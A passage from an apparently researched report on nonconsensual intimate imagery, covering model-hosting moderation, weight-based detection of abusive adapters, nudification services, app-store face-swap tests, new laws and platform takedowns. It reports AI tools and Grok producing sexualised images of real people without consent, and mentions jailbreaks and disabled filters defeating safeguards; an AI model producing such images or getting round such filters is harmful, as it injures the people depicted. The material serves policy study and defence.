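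That doesn't mean 63% of deleted models survive, because Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked. Their data excludes models that disappeared completely after deletion. The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' finding that 997 models removed from Civitai remained available through the archive they studied. Both results show that deletion often comes too late, but we can't tell from either how often it succeeds.

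Wang and colleagues also noticed a surge of copying on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. They describe it as a migration from Civitai to the archive, but the archive itself copies listings from other sites, so one bulk import would look much the same as many people moving. The number of new prohibited or restricted models on Civitai hardly changed, falling from 451 in April to 446 in May. Most of those models did not depict real people, so these figures can't be used to judge the later ban.

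Mentions of models, adapters and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025 on the forum that Medeiros and colleagues studied. They suggest that people who had used Civitai may have moved there. Their data begin on 9 June, after Civitai's ban, so they can't show what the forum was like before it. But the ban did affect some users. One wrote that since Civitai had banned celebrity adapters, "we had to make private new ones".

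Someone who once searched a public catalogue might now have to find a forum, ask for help and wait. Medeiros and colleagues identified replies that fulfilled only 62 of 17,702 requests for images. The true number is probably higher, since their software missed some kinds of post and creators may not always reply directly to the person who asked. Even so, asking a forum seems much less dependable than downloading a model from a well-organised site. This should discourage casual users more than skilled ones, who can make their own adapters.

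The ban also protects private individuals less than it protects celebrities. Models from the SDXL family made 36% of the fully generated celebrity images in Cui and colleagues' data but only 18% of those showing other people. The researchers attribute the difference to the many SDXL adapters for particular celebrities. An abuser with one photograph of a colleague can use an editing tool instead of an adapter.

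To protect people from nonconsensual intimate imagery, sites would have to restrict general models made for undressing people, as well as models of named individuals. About 40% of the explicit models Cui and colleagues found were made to depict a type of scene or person rather than a particular individual. Some of these are hard to distinguish from models that artists use for lawful adult pictures.

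### Why a model is harder to moderate than an image

Moderators can't judge a model by looking at it as they would a picture, because it is a file of numbers, so they usually start with the uploader's description. Mai and colleagues point out that such descriptions are easy to falsify and disappear when a model moves to a private channel. Even honest descriptions may contain little information. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) surveyed the descriptions and file records of 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting site and found that only 21% came with a detailed record of how they were trained.

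Searching for suspicious words isn't much better. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that people who make NCII or CSAM often use in model names, and found more than 29,000 results. They caution that such a word doesn't prove what a model is for, so a moderator would still have to examine each result.

Running a model to see what it produces can be legally risky. Testing whether it can make a nude image of a real woman could mean making one without her consent, which is a crime in England and Wales. With CSAM, the test image would itself be illegal. Mai and colleagues describe a new British legal defence that will let the government authorise organisations to test for both kinds of material. It was not yet in operation when they wrote, and the United States has no equivalent.

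Sites also have no standard fingerprint for recognising a model they have already removed. For pictures, a perceptual hash can match a known image even if someone has resized it. An ordinary file hash, a short code calculated from a file's exact contents, can identify identical copies of a model but not a new adapter trained on the same woman.

Exact matching would still help, because people copy models in bulk. Wang and colleagues found two collections on Hugging Face that appeared, from their file names, to contain the same 9,982 files. The researchers recommend that sites share hashes of the models they remove and notices of the removals. If Civitai had shared such a list in May 2025, Hugging Face could have blocked identical copies at upload, provided it had agreed to use the list.

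The law doesn't fully settle how hosts should treat these files. Under official guidance in Britain and the United States, data that can be converted into an abusive image, such as a compressed file, counts as equivalent to the image. Mai and colleagues explain that a model's weights differ from a compressed file because they can produce many pictures rather than corresponding to one. If courts treated weights as images anyway, existing offences might apply directly to models.

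Britain's 2026 offence of supplying a tool for generating fake intimate images avoids some of this uncertainty. It protects hosts that act promptly, but a host that waited five months after a clear report would probably struggle to qualify. Some US states have a comparable offence, but federal law does not.

### Reading an adapter's weights

Africa and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tried to identify what an adapter draws without trusting its description or generating a picture. The table that an adapter adds to the base model's weights, $\Delta W = BA$, is a sum of simpler parts:

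$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

In each part, $v_i$ describes the input that triggers the change, $u_i$ describes what the change adds to the network's activity, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the change. The researchers keep only $u_1$, from the strongest part. If an adapter has learned one face, $u_1$ should mostly reflect that face, whatever word the user types to call it up. For one version of Stable Diffusion, the researchers combine $u_1$ from 16 layers into a list of 12,480 numbers. An ordinary computer can calculate this list, so a site could calculate one for every upload.

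Researchers couldn't lawfully or ethically train a detector on adapters for CSAM, so they used the apparent age of a face as a harmless substitute. They trained 300 adapters on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults, and tested whether a simple classifier could identify an adapter's group from its weights alone. The classifier's area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was 0.993.

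AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random example of what it is looking for than to a random example of anything else:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{target}} > s_{\text{other}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 0.993 is an average of three comparisons, each between one age group and the other two. It doesn't mean the detector is right 99.3% of the time, because its accuracy depends on the score at which a site flags an adapter.

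The score comes from 300 adapters that the researchers made themselves, each with a single subject, and not from the 63,288 in the survey, which people had made for all sorts of purposes. Real adapters may mix several subjects or go through repeated rounds of training. Each detector also works for only one base model, so a site would need a separate detector for every popular model. Africa and colleagues say that their results don't guarantee success on adapters that combine children with sexual content.

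The detector never confidently assigned an age group to any of 627 adapters for unrelated subjects such as birds, textures and landscapes. The researchers also count as a success its low confidence on 100 adapters of people whose ages they had not labelled. But those people do belong to age groups, so the low confidence could also mean that the detector works less well on faces from a different source.

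An imperfect detector could still save moderators a lot of work. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 uploaded adapters are abusive, and that a site's detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 45 abusive adapters and about 100 harmless ones. Deleting all 145 automatically would be unfair to most of their uploaders, but moderators could review them far more easily than the full 10,000.

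For NCII, the larger difficulty is telling whether an adapter depicts a victim, which takes more than detecting the category of subject it draws. Finding both a child and sexual content in an adapter would be strong evidence of abuse, but either a stranger or the woman herself could have made an adapter that draws her nude, and its weights don't show which. To recognise a particular victim, a site would presumably need reference material made from her photographs, which she might not want to provide. Africa and colleagues tested categories of subject and did not try to identify individuals.

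### Checking before publication

Because copies of a model can remain in circulation after a site deletes it, Cui and colleagues argue that sites should focus on blocking harmful models before they are published. Hawkins and colleagues suggest requiring anyone who uploads a model of a person to state whether that person consented and to provide evidence. This would put the burden on the uploader, who is better placed than a moderator to know whether the person consented. It would also inconvenience adult performers who make models of themselves, and sites would have to store sensitive documents securely.

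Weight screening might help enforce such a rule. In a wider test with 957 adapters, Africa and colleagues' method distinguished faces from birds, scenes, objects and other subjects with an average AUROC of 0.976. A site could use a similar detector to hold for review any adapter that appears to depict a person but has no consent statement. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would delay adapters of invented people too.

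Companies that run models for their users have more control. Two commercial services that generate images online hosted 3,930 of the models that Wang and colleagues had identified. These companies can apply their own filters, as other hosts do, even if a model's maker supplied none.

Hugging Face may also have some influence over the archive, even though the archive itself lacks rules. In Wang and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the archive's 8,318 listings had at least one download link to a file on Hugging Face, and just 424 accounts had uploaded those files. The closures of the piracy sites Megaupload and Kino.to suggest that removing stored files does more than closing a site that only links to them, at least when no other host has a copy. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report problems, but about 80% of the collections containing these files had no description or an empty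 one, so moderators would have to search for the files themselves.

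## What can be done about nudification services and the firms that supply them?

Nudification services rely on ordinary companies to keep them online, collect payments and bring in customers, so those companies can make the services harder to use. Governments have also begun to ban the services. So far, new apps have appeared soon after app stores removed old ones, and posting on other sites rose after a large deepfake site closed. Nobody has measured whether people now make fewer images in total.

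### How an altered model becomes a product

Without a nudification service, someone who can't run an image model has to find a person who can. On the anonymous forum that Cui and colleagues studied, only 22.6% of requests received a response. The operator of a nudification service takes a model that can undress people in photographs, often one that somebody else trained, and runs it on rented computers. Customers upload a photograph through a simple web page or app and wait for the result.

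The operator buys much of the rest from other firms:

| What the operator buys | What it provides | Likely effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting and security | A website that stays online | The site goes down until the operator finds another company |
| Sign-in with an existing account | A way to start without registering | New customers have to register, and some give up |
| Card payments | Income | Fewer customers pay, because other methods are less convenient |
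| Advertising | Customers who weren't looking for such a service | Fewer new customers, but regular ones remain |
| App-store listing | Search, installation and payment in one place | The app loses all three, though a website may survive |

The last column is reasoning, since researchers have measured few of these effects.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 websites that turn uploaded photographs of real people into nude images or videos. Together they received over 40 million unique visitors a month, and the most popular site received 9 million. All appeared to be accessible from the United Kingdom on 1 April 2026, and only two checked that users were adults.

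Direct visits, for example by typing in the address or using a bookmark, made up 52.4% of traffic to the ten largest sites. Search engines and advertisers can't cut off these visits, but their role may be larger than the figure suggests, because some regular customers may have first found the site through an advertisement.

Mainstream platforms also send people to these tools. The OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026) summarises the institute's finding that YouTube and X directed over 5.7 million users to them between December 2025 and March 2026. That is about 1.4 million a month, less than 4% of the 40 million monthly visitors, although the two figures cover different periods and may count people differently. If many of the 1.4 million were new customers, the links would matter more than this small share suggests.

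### Testing what the services refuse

On 2 December 2026, the day the EU's ban took effect, the online publication Indicator checked the ten most visited nudification websites. Nine were accessible from Germany and Italy that morning (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The websites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total of more than 38 million.

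The reporters also tested ten sites with a photorealistic picture of a person who doesn't exist, to avoid creating an abusive image of a real person. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began to undress it without payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. Free results remove an obstacle that might stop a teenager who has no bank card.

The sites mainly relied on checkboxes and pop-up warnings asking users to confirm they had consent, which can't stop anyone willing to lie. But the tests don't strictly prove that the sites would accept a photograph of a real person without consent, because a nude picture of an invented person isn't NCII. Mantzarlis argues that regulators need either full access to how the services process photographs or legal protection for tests with real pictures people have donated.

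Apps that don't present themselves as nudification tools can produce the same kind of image. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, tested apps that put one person's face on another person's body. They found 420 apps by searching Apple's and Google's app stores for "face swap". Of these, 155 worked and let users supply both pictures. In each of those, they tried four swaps that put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using AI-generated pictures of men and women with light and dark skin.

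| Result | Apple | Google | Both stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed all four swaps | 68 of 85 (80%) | 41 of 70 (59%) | 109 of 155 (70%) |
| Allowed some | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Refused all four | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

Eighty-one percent of the apps allowed at least one swap, more than the 70% usually reported to have complied. Of the 16 inconsistent apps, eight failed only on pictures of people with dark skin. This is a small number, but it suggests some filters protect people unequally.

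Google requires apps that offer generative AI to block restricted content, while Apple has no specific rule of this kind. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference between the stores. But most of the tested apps in Google's store allowed every swap, so the rule evidently isn't enough. Some apps displayed a warning against explicit pictures and then made the swap anyway.

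The unsafe apps had almost 60 million downloads on Google Play, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores could be used*. Most people who downloaded them presumably wanted harmless pictures. Zeng told Indicator that the underlying models weren't designed to prevent nudification, and that neither the app developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions. The 30 apps that refused every swap show that a developer can offer face swapping and still block nudity.

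App store reviewers who read only an app's description would miss the problem, because none of the 155 descriptions mentioned nudification, though 45 encouraged users to swap faces with friends, family or other people they knew. An earlier 404 Media investigation, *Apple's Huge "Dual Use" Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away*, described apps that looked harmless in Apple's store but were advertised elsewhere as able to make nonconsensual images.

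### What each ban requires

Under the new bans, the authorities may have to prove what a tool was for, what it can do, or that its provider took too few precautions, depending on the law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives regulators two ways to act against a provider. They can show that the system's intended purpose is to make intimate images without consent. Otherwise, they must show that the system can reproducibly make such images without significant technical modification, that the provider could reasonably have foreseen this, and that the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

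To be adequate, safeguards have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The provider also has to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

A service for making consensual nude images can stay lawful, but it needs a reliable way to obtain the depicted person's consent and show it later. A checkbox for the uploader seems unlikely to be enough. The ban covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexual acts, not partial nudity, so it would exclude many of the bikini pictures that Grok posted in January. It can cover a face-swapped nude, even though the body is someone else's, because the depiction needn't match the person's actual appearance.

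National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU rules, are the main enforcers of the EU's ban on AI nudification apps, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* adds that individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines explaining the ban, so the details may still change.

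The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, but Jarovsky notes that for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two. A service with a yearly turnover of €2 million would therefore be fined at most €140,000. A highly profitable operator might accept that as a cost of business if it could stay online.

Mai and colleagues explain that liability under the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 depends on intent, so a tool's ability to make abusive images isn't enough by itself. To prove intent, prosecutors may have to rely on how someone advertised the tool, where it circulated, and the requests and file names stored with it. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions yet in England and Wales or the United States that would show how much evidence a court will require.

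Minnesota's law, HF 1606, forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, software or another service from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person. It also forbids nudifying such a picture for a user or advertising a nudification service. It exempts services that require a person to apply substantial technical or artistic skill.

Texas has a narrower test, which covers only AI systems developed or distributed with the "sole intent" of producing such material. An operator might escape it by adding a few harmless features. Daffalla and colleagues found that 68% of the face-swap apps in their study also advertised other features.

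### Where a general image editor fits

A general editor can use the same technique to remove a coat or a tourist in the background. Applying the three laws to different products shows how much depends on the choice of test:

| Product | European Union | England and Wales | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website advertised for undressing people without consent | Unlawful because of its purpose | Probably unlawful because of its purpose | Unlawful because of its function |
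| General AI editor with strong filters | Lawful if the safeguards are adequate | Probably lawful | Uncertain if an occasional request gets through |
| Face-swap app that allows nude swaps | Probably unlawful without adequate safeguards | Hard to prosecute unless other evidence reveals its purpose | Probably unlawful |
| Editor that requires skilled manual work | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Exempt if it requires substantial skill |

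These outcomes are probable rather than certain because courts have not yet ruled on them. In Minnesota, it is unclear whether a company "allows" nudification when a jailbreak defeats a serious filter. If courts decide that it does, a careful company would face the same liability as one that never installed a filter, and might stop offering AI editing there. The European approach avoids this problem by making the outcome depend on the quality of the safeguards, but regulators then need enough technical knowledge to judge them.

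The British approach gives general-purpose image editors the most protection, but it leaves a gap for face-swap apps with harmless descriptions, the kind Daffalla and colleagues found. An operator who advertises openly takes a greater legal risk, so the law might push some operators to describe their services more vaguely. That would still help a little if fewer people then recognised what the services could do.

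Under the European ban, supplying an open-weight model with only a separate filter may not be enough, because users can easily switch the filter off. The regulation requires providers to consider foreseeable ways around their safeguards that need no significant technical modification. Retraining a model to add an ability it lacks looks more like a significant modification, which gives developers a legal reason to filter their training data. Which corrections count as reasonable also depends on how the developer released the system, for example as an open-source download.

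App stores also have trouble telling nudification services from general editors, because both use ordinary editing techniques. Running an app is the most direct test, but Mai and colleagues warn that it could produce illegal images. Testing with images of AI-generated adults, as Daffalla and colleagues did, avoids creating an abusive picture of a real person. They found 125 apps that allowed at least one of four test swaps, so a store could run a similar check before listing an app and again after updates. The check would miss an app that behaved differently during review, but it would catch apps with no filter.

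### Removing apps and advertisements

App stores have mostly removed apps after outsiders found them. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, identified more than 100 nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores. Each company removed more than two dozen, but by April the group had found new ones, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Without download counts from before and after the removals, it isn't clear whether all the users of the old apps switched to the new ones.

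The stores also earn money from these apps, taking up to 30% of in-app purchases, according to Android Authority's *Google and Apple hosted dozens of AI "nudify" apps despite platform policies*. In Daffalla and colleagues' study, 56% of the unsafe face-swap apps required a purchase, at an average price of $5.47, so a store could earn about $1.64 from one such purchase. This income gives the stores less reason to look for unsafe apps, though it doesn't show that they keep them for the money.

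The European Commission is now trying to get the app stores to do more. On the day the ban began, it used the Digital Services Act, the EU law on large platforms' responsibilities, to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. A regulator may get further by questioning two app stores than by pursuing hundreds of developers in different countries. Of the 70 Android apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested, only three had developers based in the United States, while 13 came from India and ten from China.

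Advertising has been just as hard to stop. In June 2025, Meta promised a crackdown and sued the company behind a network of nudification services, a case cited by Ding and colleagues. Meta nevertheless ran more than 25,000 ads for such services that year, according to Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers*. Indicator then found at least 4,431 ads that had appeared since 4 December 2025, promoting 13 websites and six apps.

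Some of the advertisements led to services that never delivered the promised pictures, probably because scammers had copied the idea, so counting advertisements overstates the number of working services. Scams might discourage some customers, but the advertisements still present the abuse as normal.

When a service closes, its customers may keep looking for it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* found advertisements on X that used the names of popular but defunct tools to attract people searching for them. It also found that Google, Yahoo and Bing each returned at least one link leading to an intimate deepfake tool among the first 20 results for common search terms. Search engines could remove those links without knowing who runs the services, and the piracy experiments suggest that changing the first page of results can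 affect what people choose.

### Cutting off payments and going to court

In August 2025, the National Association of Attorneys General, which represents the chief legal officers of US states, asked Apple Pay and Google Pay to stop processing payments for services that make nonconsensual sexual images. On 17 July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent Apple and Google letters that named 13 apps and gave the companies 28 days to remove them and cut ties with their developers (Malwarebytes, *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits*, 2026). His argument concerned the payments the companies handled as well as their moderation of the stores.

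Chiu had already sued the operators of a group of nudification websites in 2024. There seem to be no published visitor counts from before and after that lawsuit or Meta's, so their effect on use is unknown. Court cases can also be slow when operators hide their identities or live abroad. A payment company, however, can end its contract with an operator without first winning a case.

The clearest example of payment pressure is Civitai, which changed its rules after payment processors objected to some of its content. A public company that wants to keep its ordinary customers has a lot to lose from such pressure. But *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) notes that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream processors withdrew. It also cites research in which websites with other kinds of harmful content found new advertisers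 or other ways to earn money.

Losing card payments probably hurts a nudification service even if it accepts cryptocurrency, because casual customers may not own any. The loss would have less effect on a service that gives away its first results. Of the unsafe face-swap apps in Daffalla and colleagues' study, 44% required no purchase. Free services still need income, so losing card payments could reduce their number over time, but nobody has measured this.

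### After a large deepfake site closed

On 5 May 2025, one of the largest sites for sharing sexual deepfakes shut down, saying a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish NCII. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on three other websites.

For each deepfake section of those websites, they estimated how many posts would have appeared without the two events. They combined other pornographic sections of the same website into a "synthetic control", a weighted average that matched the deepfake section's earlier activity:

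$$\hat{Y}_t = \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}$$

Here $Y_{jt}$ is the number of posts in comparison section $j$ in week $t$, and the weights $w_j$ are never negative and add up to one. The estimated effect is the actual number of posts minus $\hat{Y}_t$, averaged over 23 weeks. The researchers then repeated the calculation for each comparison section, as though it were the affected one, and ranked the sections by how sharply each departed from its own control.

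| Section | Weekly posts compared with the control | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated images | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| Anonymous forum, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The forum had the largest increase, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than for Website A's. By chance alone, a section would rank first of 27 about 4% of the time and first of 10 about 10% of the time. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on the forum, 86% asked for AI-generated or otherwise faked sexual images of real people. The number of new contributors also rose on Website A and in Website B's AI section.

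Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity mostly moved instead of falling, but their figures suggest a more complicated change. The closed site had gathered 48,734 posts over about seven years, an average of roughly 130 a week. Website A's increase alone was more than five times that, so the closed site's former users can't explain most of the rise unless that site had become far busier near the end.

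Better image tools may explain some of the increase. They would increase posting in deepfake sections but not in the ordinary pornography sections used for comparison, which would make the estimated effect too large. Civitai's ban on models of real people also came in May 2025 and may have sent some users to forums. On Website A, the increase began in mid-March, before both the vote and the closure.

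The study therefore gives good evidence that the closure and the new law didn't cause an immediate collapse in posting elsewhere. It can't show whether total activity would have been higher without them. It also counted posts and contributors, not viewers, so it would have missed any viewers of the closed site who never posted and gave up after it closed.

The closed site was mainly for sharing and requesting deepfakes, so its loss would have mattered little to someone using a nudification app. But the closure shows how much power a supplier can have, because one company's decision ended a site that had lasted seven years. The site had itself opened about a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake community in 2018.

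Similar closures in another market had the same weakness. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a study of two large sex-advertising sites that closed in 2018, around the time of a new US law. Within months, advertisements and visits increased on foreign sites beyond the reach of US courts.

### Acting against many services at once

Acting against many sites at once may work better than closing one, as with the British piracy blocks. Closing the largest nudification website would leave 180 others on the institute's list, and the closed site's 9 million monthly visitors could find several of them with a simple search.

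A supplier that serves many nudification sites could affect them all with one decision. Mantzarlis found that the largest sites still relied on mainstream companies, including Google and Cloudflare, which provides security and other services to websites. If such companies withdrew together rather than one at a time, operators would have to replace several services at once, and casual users would run into broken links and unfamiliar payment pages.

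Suppliers can also make mistakes, and a company that loses its hosting may have little chance to appeal. Lawful adult businesses have particular reason to worry, because payment companies may find it easier to refuse all sexual content than to check for consent. Suppliers could limit this harm by acting on a regulator's finding or a test like Daffalla and colleagues', and by giving the operator a chance to show that its safeguards work.

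Researchers could use the European ban to test whether broad action works. They could track app downloads and visits from EU countries to all known services, adding new ones as they appear, and compare the results with those from places without such a ban. Counting only the ten sites that were largest in October would make the ban look successful even if all their customers had moved to other sites.

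## What can the platforms where images are shared do?

Platforms can remove a reported image within a day or two and recognise many later copies of it, but most of this work starts after people have seen the image. An experiment on X in 2024 suggests platforms act much faster when a law requires it. US law has required removal within 48 hours of a valid request since May 2026, but there is little public evidence yet of how well platforms comply.

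### From a report to a removal

Removal usually begins with the victim, who first has to learn that the image exists. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes victims finding out through a casual search or from friends or strangers. Some pay a service to look for further copies. The victim then has to find a reporting form, if the site has one, and give the platform the image's location.

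Next, the platform checks the report. The picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented, so moderators mostly have to rely on what the person reporting it tells them. Asking for identity documents would make false reports harder, but it would also force a frightened person to send sensitive documents to the company that is displaying the picture.

If the platform accepts the report, it takes the image down and may suspend the account that posted it. It can also calculate a perceptual hash, a compact fingerprint of the image, and use it to find other copies and block new ones. A copy on a different site needs a separate report unless the two companies share their hashes.

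### How a perceptual hash recognises a copy

A perceptual hash records a picture's broad pattern of light and dark, so unlike an ordinary file hash, it mostly stays the same when someone resizes the picture or saves it in another format.

In one simple method, software shrinks the picture to a grey grid nine squares wide and eight high. It compares each square with its neighbour on the right and writes 1 if the neighbour is brighter and 0 if it isn't. Each row gives eight comparisons, so the whole picture gives 64 bits. If four neighbouring squares have brightness 40, 60, 55 and 80, the bits are 1, 0, 1. Adding 10 to every value brightens the picture but leaves the bits unchanged.

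To compare two hashes $h$ and $g$, the software counts the positions where they differ:

$$d(h,g)=\sum_{i=1}^{64}|h_i-g_i|$$

It reports a match if $d$ is no larger than a chosen tolerance. A higher tolerance catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. If the bits were random and the tolerance were 10, two unrelated pictures would match about once in 100 million comparisons. But a platform compares each upload with its whole list, so with two million hashes, about one harmless upload in 50 would match by chance. Practical systems use longer hashes, which make chance matches far rarer. Real pictures are less varied than random bits, so moderators still need to check the matches.

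A platform can't use this method to catch an image that nobody has reported, because its list contains no similar image to match. Li and colleagues also call hashing a partial solution for known images, since edited copies can go undetected.

AI generation makes the first problem worse. A film studio can give YouTube a reference copy before anyone uploads the film. Someone who fears a former partner will post a real intimate photograph can also register it in advance, if she has a copy. But the victim of a nudification app has nothing to register until the abuser has made the image and she has obtained it. The abuser can then make a different image from the same ordinary photograph, which may need a new report.

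Platforms could use a classifier to detect nudity in images they have never seen. This works best on a site that bans all nudity. X has allowed consensual adult content since 2024, so a classifier there would flag a lot of lawful material along with the abuse.

### One hash for many platforms

StopNCII.org lets an adult send the hash of an intimate image to several companies at once. The Revenge Porn Helpline, part of the British charity SWGfL, runs it. The software calculates the hash on the user's own phone or computer. The image never leaves the device, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Marks Major Milestone in the Fight Against Non-Consensual Intimate Image Abuse*.

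SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reported over 785,000 cases, with nearly twice as many images registered as a year earlier. It listed 17 participating services, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snap, Reddit, X, Bluesky, Microsoft's search engine Bing and OnlyFans. YouTube and Discord were not on the list. According to O'Brien's *Google will use hashes to find and remove nonconsensual intimate imagery*, Google announced that it would start using hashes of the registered images in its search engine.

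Two million is the number of images people registered, not the number of uploads the participating companies blocked. A match doesn't guarantee removal either. SWGfL explains that each match goes to the company's moderators, who decide under the company's own rules whether to remove the image. Forums devoted to abusive images also have no reason to join the scheme.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told SWGfL that it would soon start sharing hashes of intimate images it had removed from its own apps. This could save victims a lot of work, because one successful report to Instagram might help block the image on other participating sites, even if the victim had never heard of StopNCII.

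### What X removed in 2024

Li and colleagues tested whether the kind of report a victim files affects how quickly a platform acts. They generated 50 realistic nude pictures of people who don't exist and posted them on X from ten accounts. They reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 under X's own policy against nonconsensual nudity, then monitored the posts for three weeks.

| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as nonconsensual nudity |
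|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 25 of 25, all within 25 hours | 0 of 25 |
| What happened to the five accounts | All temporarily suspended | No action |

Chance can't plausibly explain such a complete difference. But the experiment covered only X, and the researchers deliberately kept the audience small, so X might have responded differently to an image that many people saw and reported.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, exposes platforms to liability if they ignore valid copyright notices, but no federal law at the time required them to remove intimate images of adults. Qiwei Li, the study's lead author, told Hindi (2026) in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't."

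Copyright is still a poor remedy for most victims. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a victim can use it for a picture she took of herself but not for one that a friend or former partner took. She also has to give her full name and address. A companion paper, *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), argues more broadly that a law designed to protect copyright holders serves victims badly.

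The copyright result is less reassuring for uploaders. An image made entirely by AI generally has no copyright under current US law, so X probably removed 25 images in response to invalid copyright claims. Platforms that fear liability may remove material without checking the complaint closely.

### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, created a takedown rule specifically for intimate images. The rule covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host user content, as well as those that regularly publish NCII. It exempts email and internet access providers.

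The person shown, or someone authorised to act for them, must sign a request that identifies the image. According to the National Law Review, the request must also include contact details and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

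The scope of that last duty is unclear. A resized copy shows the same picture but isn't an identical file, and the wording doesn't plainly require a platform to keep checking later uploads. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* argues that such ambiguities let companies choose between doing the minimum and making a serious effort. A platform that already uses perceptual hashes could catch resized copies and keep checking later uploads at little extra cost.

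The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces the rule. Platforms had to comply by 19 May 2026, when the FTC (2026) also opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act or have no reporting process. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), which also suggests that platforms number each request and keep victims informed of its progress.

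So far the FTC has mostly sent letters. Shortly before the deadline, it reminded large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, of their duties (ABA Journal, *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*, 2026). A day after the deadline, it warned 12 companies that offer nudification tools about potential violations, such as having no way to request removal. The FTC said these warnings were not a formal determination that anyone had broken the law.

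Takedown rules are poorly suited to nudification services. If a service shows its result only to the customer, the person in the photograph has no way of knowing there is anything to report. The letters might still have some effect by warning operators that the agency is watching.

In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which advises victims whose takedown requests have gone unanswered. It does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or fine under the 48-hour rule by early December. That could mean platforms are complying or investigations take time, but it is hard to tell which without figures on complaints.

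The Act's criminal provisions have already led to a prison sentence. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that a man whose crimes involved both real and AI-generated sexual images was sentenced to 15 years. He had also threatened many victims with violence, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone who shares a single image could expect.

### Tests since the law took effect

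For Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, reporters checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the law's deadline, looking for a way to report synthetic intimate images. By 19 May they had found one on all of them except Apple's App Store.

Many of the forms were hard to find or didn't clearly apply to AI images. Bluesky required an account, which a victim may not have, and placed the option under "Adult content". Snap's app had no option specifically for deepfakes. X had added one that named the Act. Rachel Keels, a Cornell Tech student, also found that ads for paid removal services could push the free forms down the search results, and some of those services didn't specialise in this kind of image.

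Having a form doesn't ensure that a platform removes images, and the reporters didn't test whether any did. The most direct test would be to repeat the 2024 experiment under the new law, but this would be legally difficult. The Act protects identifiable people, so a request about an invented person would not be valid.

Abuse remained on X in the months before the deadline, even after X had restricted Grok's image editing. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled about two million public conversations with the chatbot between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of them. Using an AI model and human reviewers, the researchers found sexualised images of real people made without consent in about 3% of those they could analyse, or roughly 1,500.

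This is a far smaller share than in the January counts of sexualised images on X, although those counts used broader definitions. The abuse continued throughout the period. Private individuals made up 22.7% of the targets, content creators 25.1% and celebrities 23.9%. Four-fifths of targets appeared to be women or girls.

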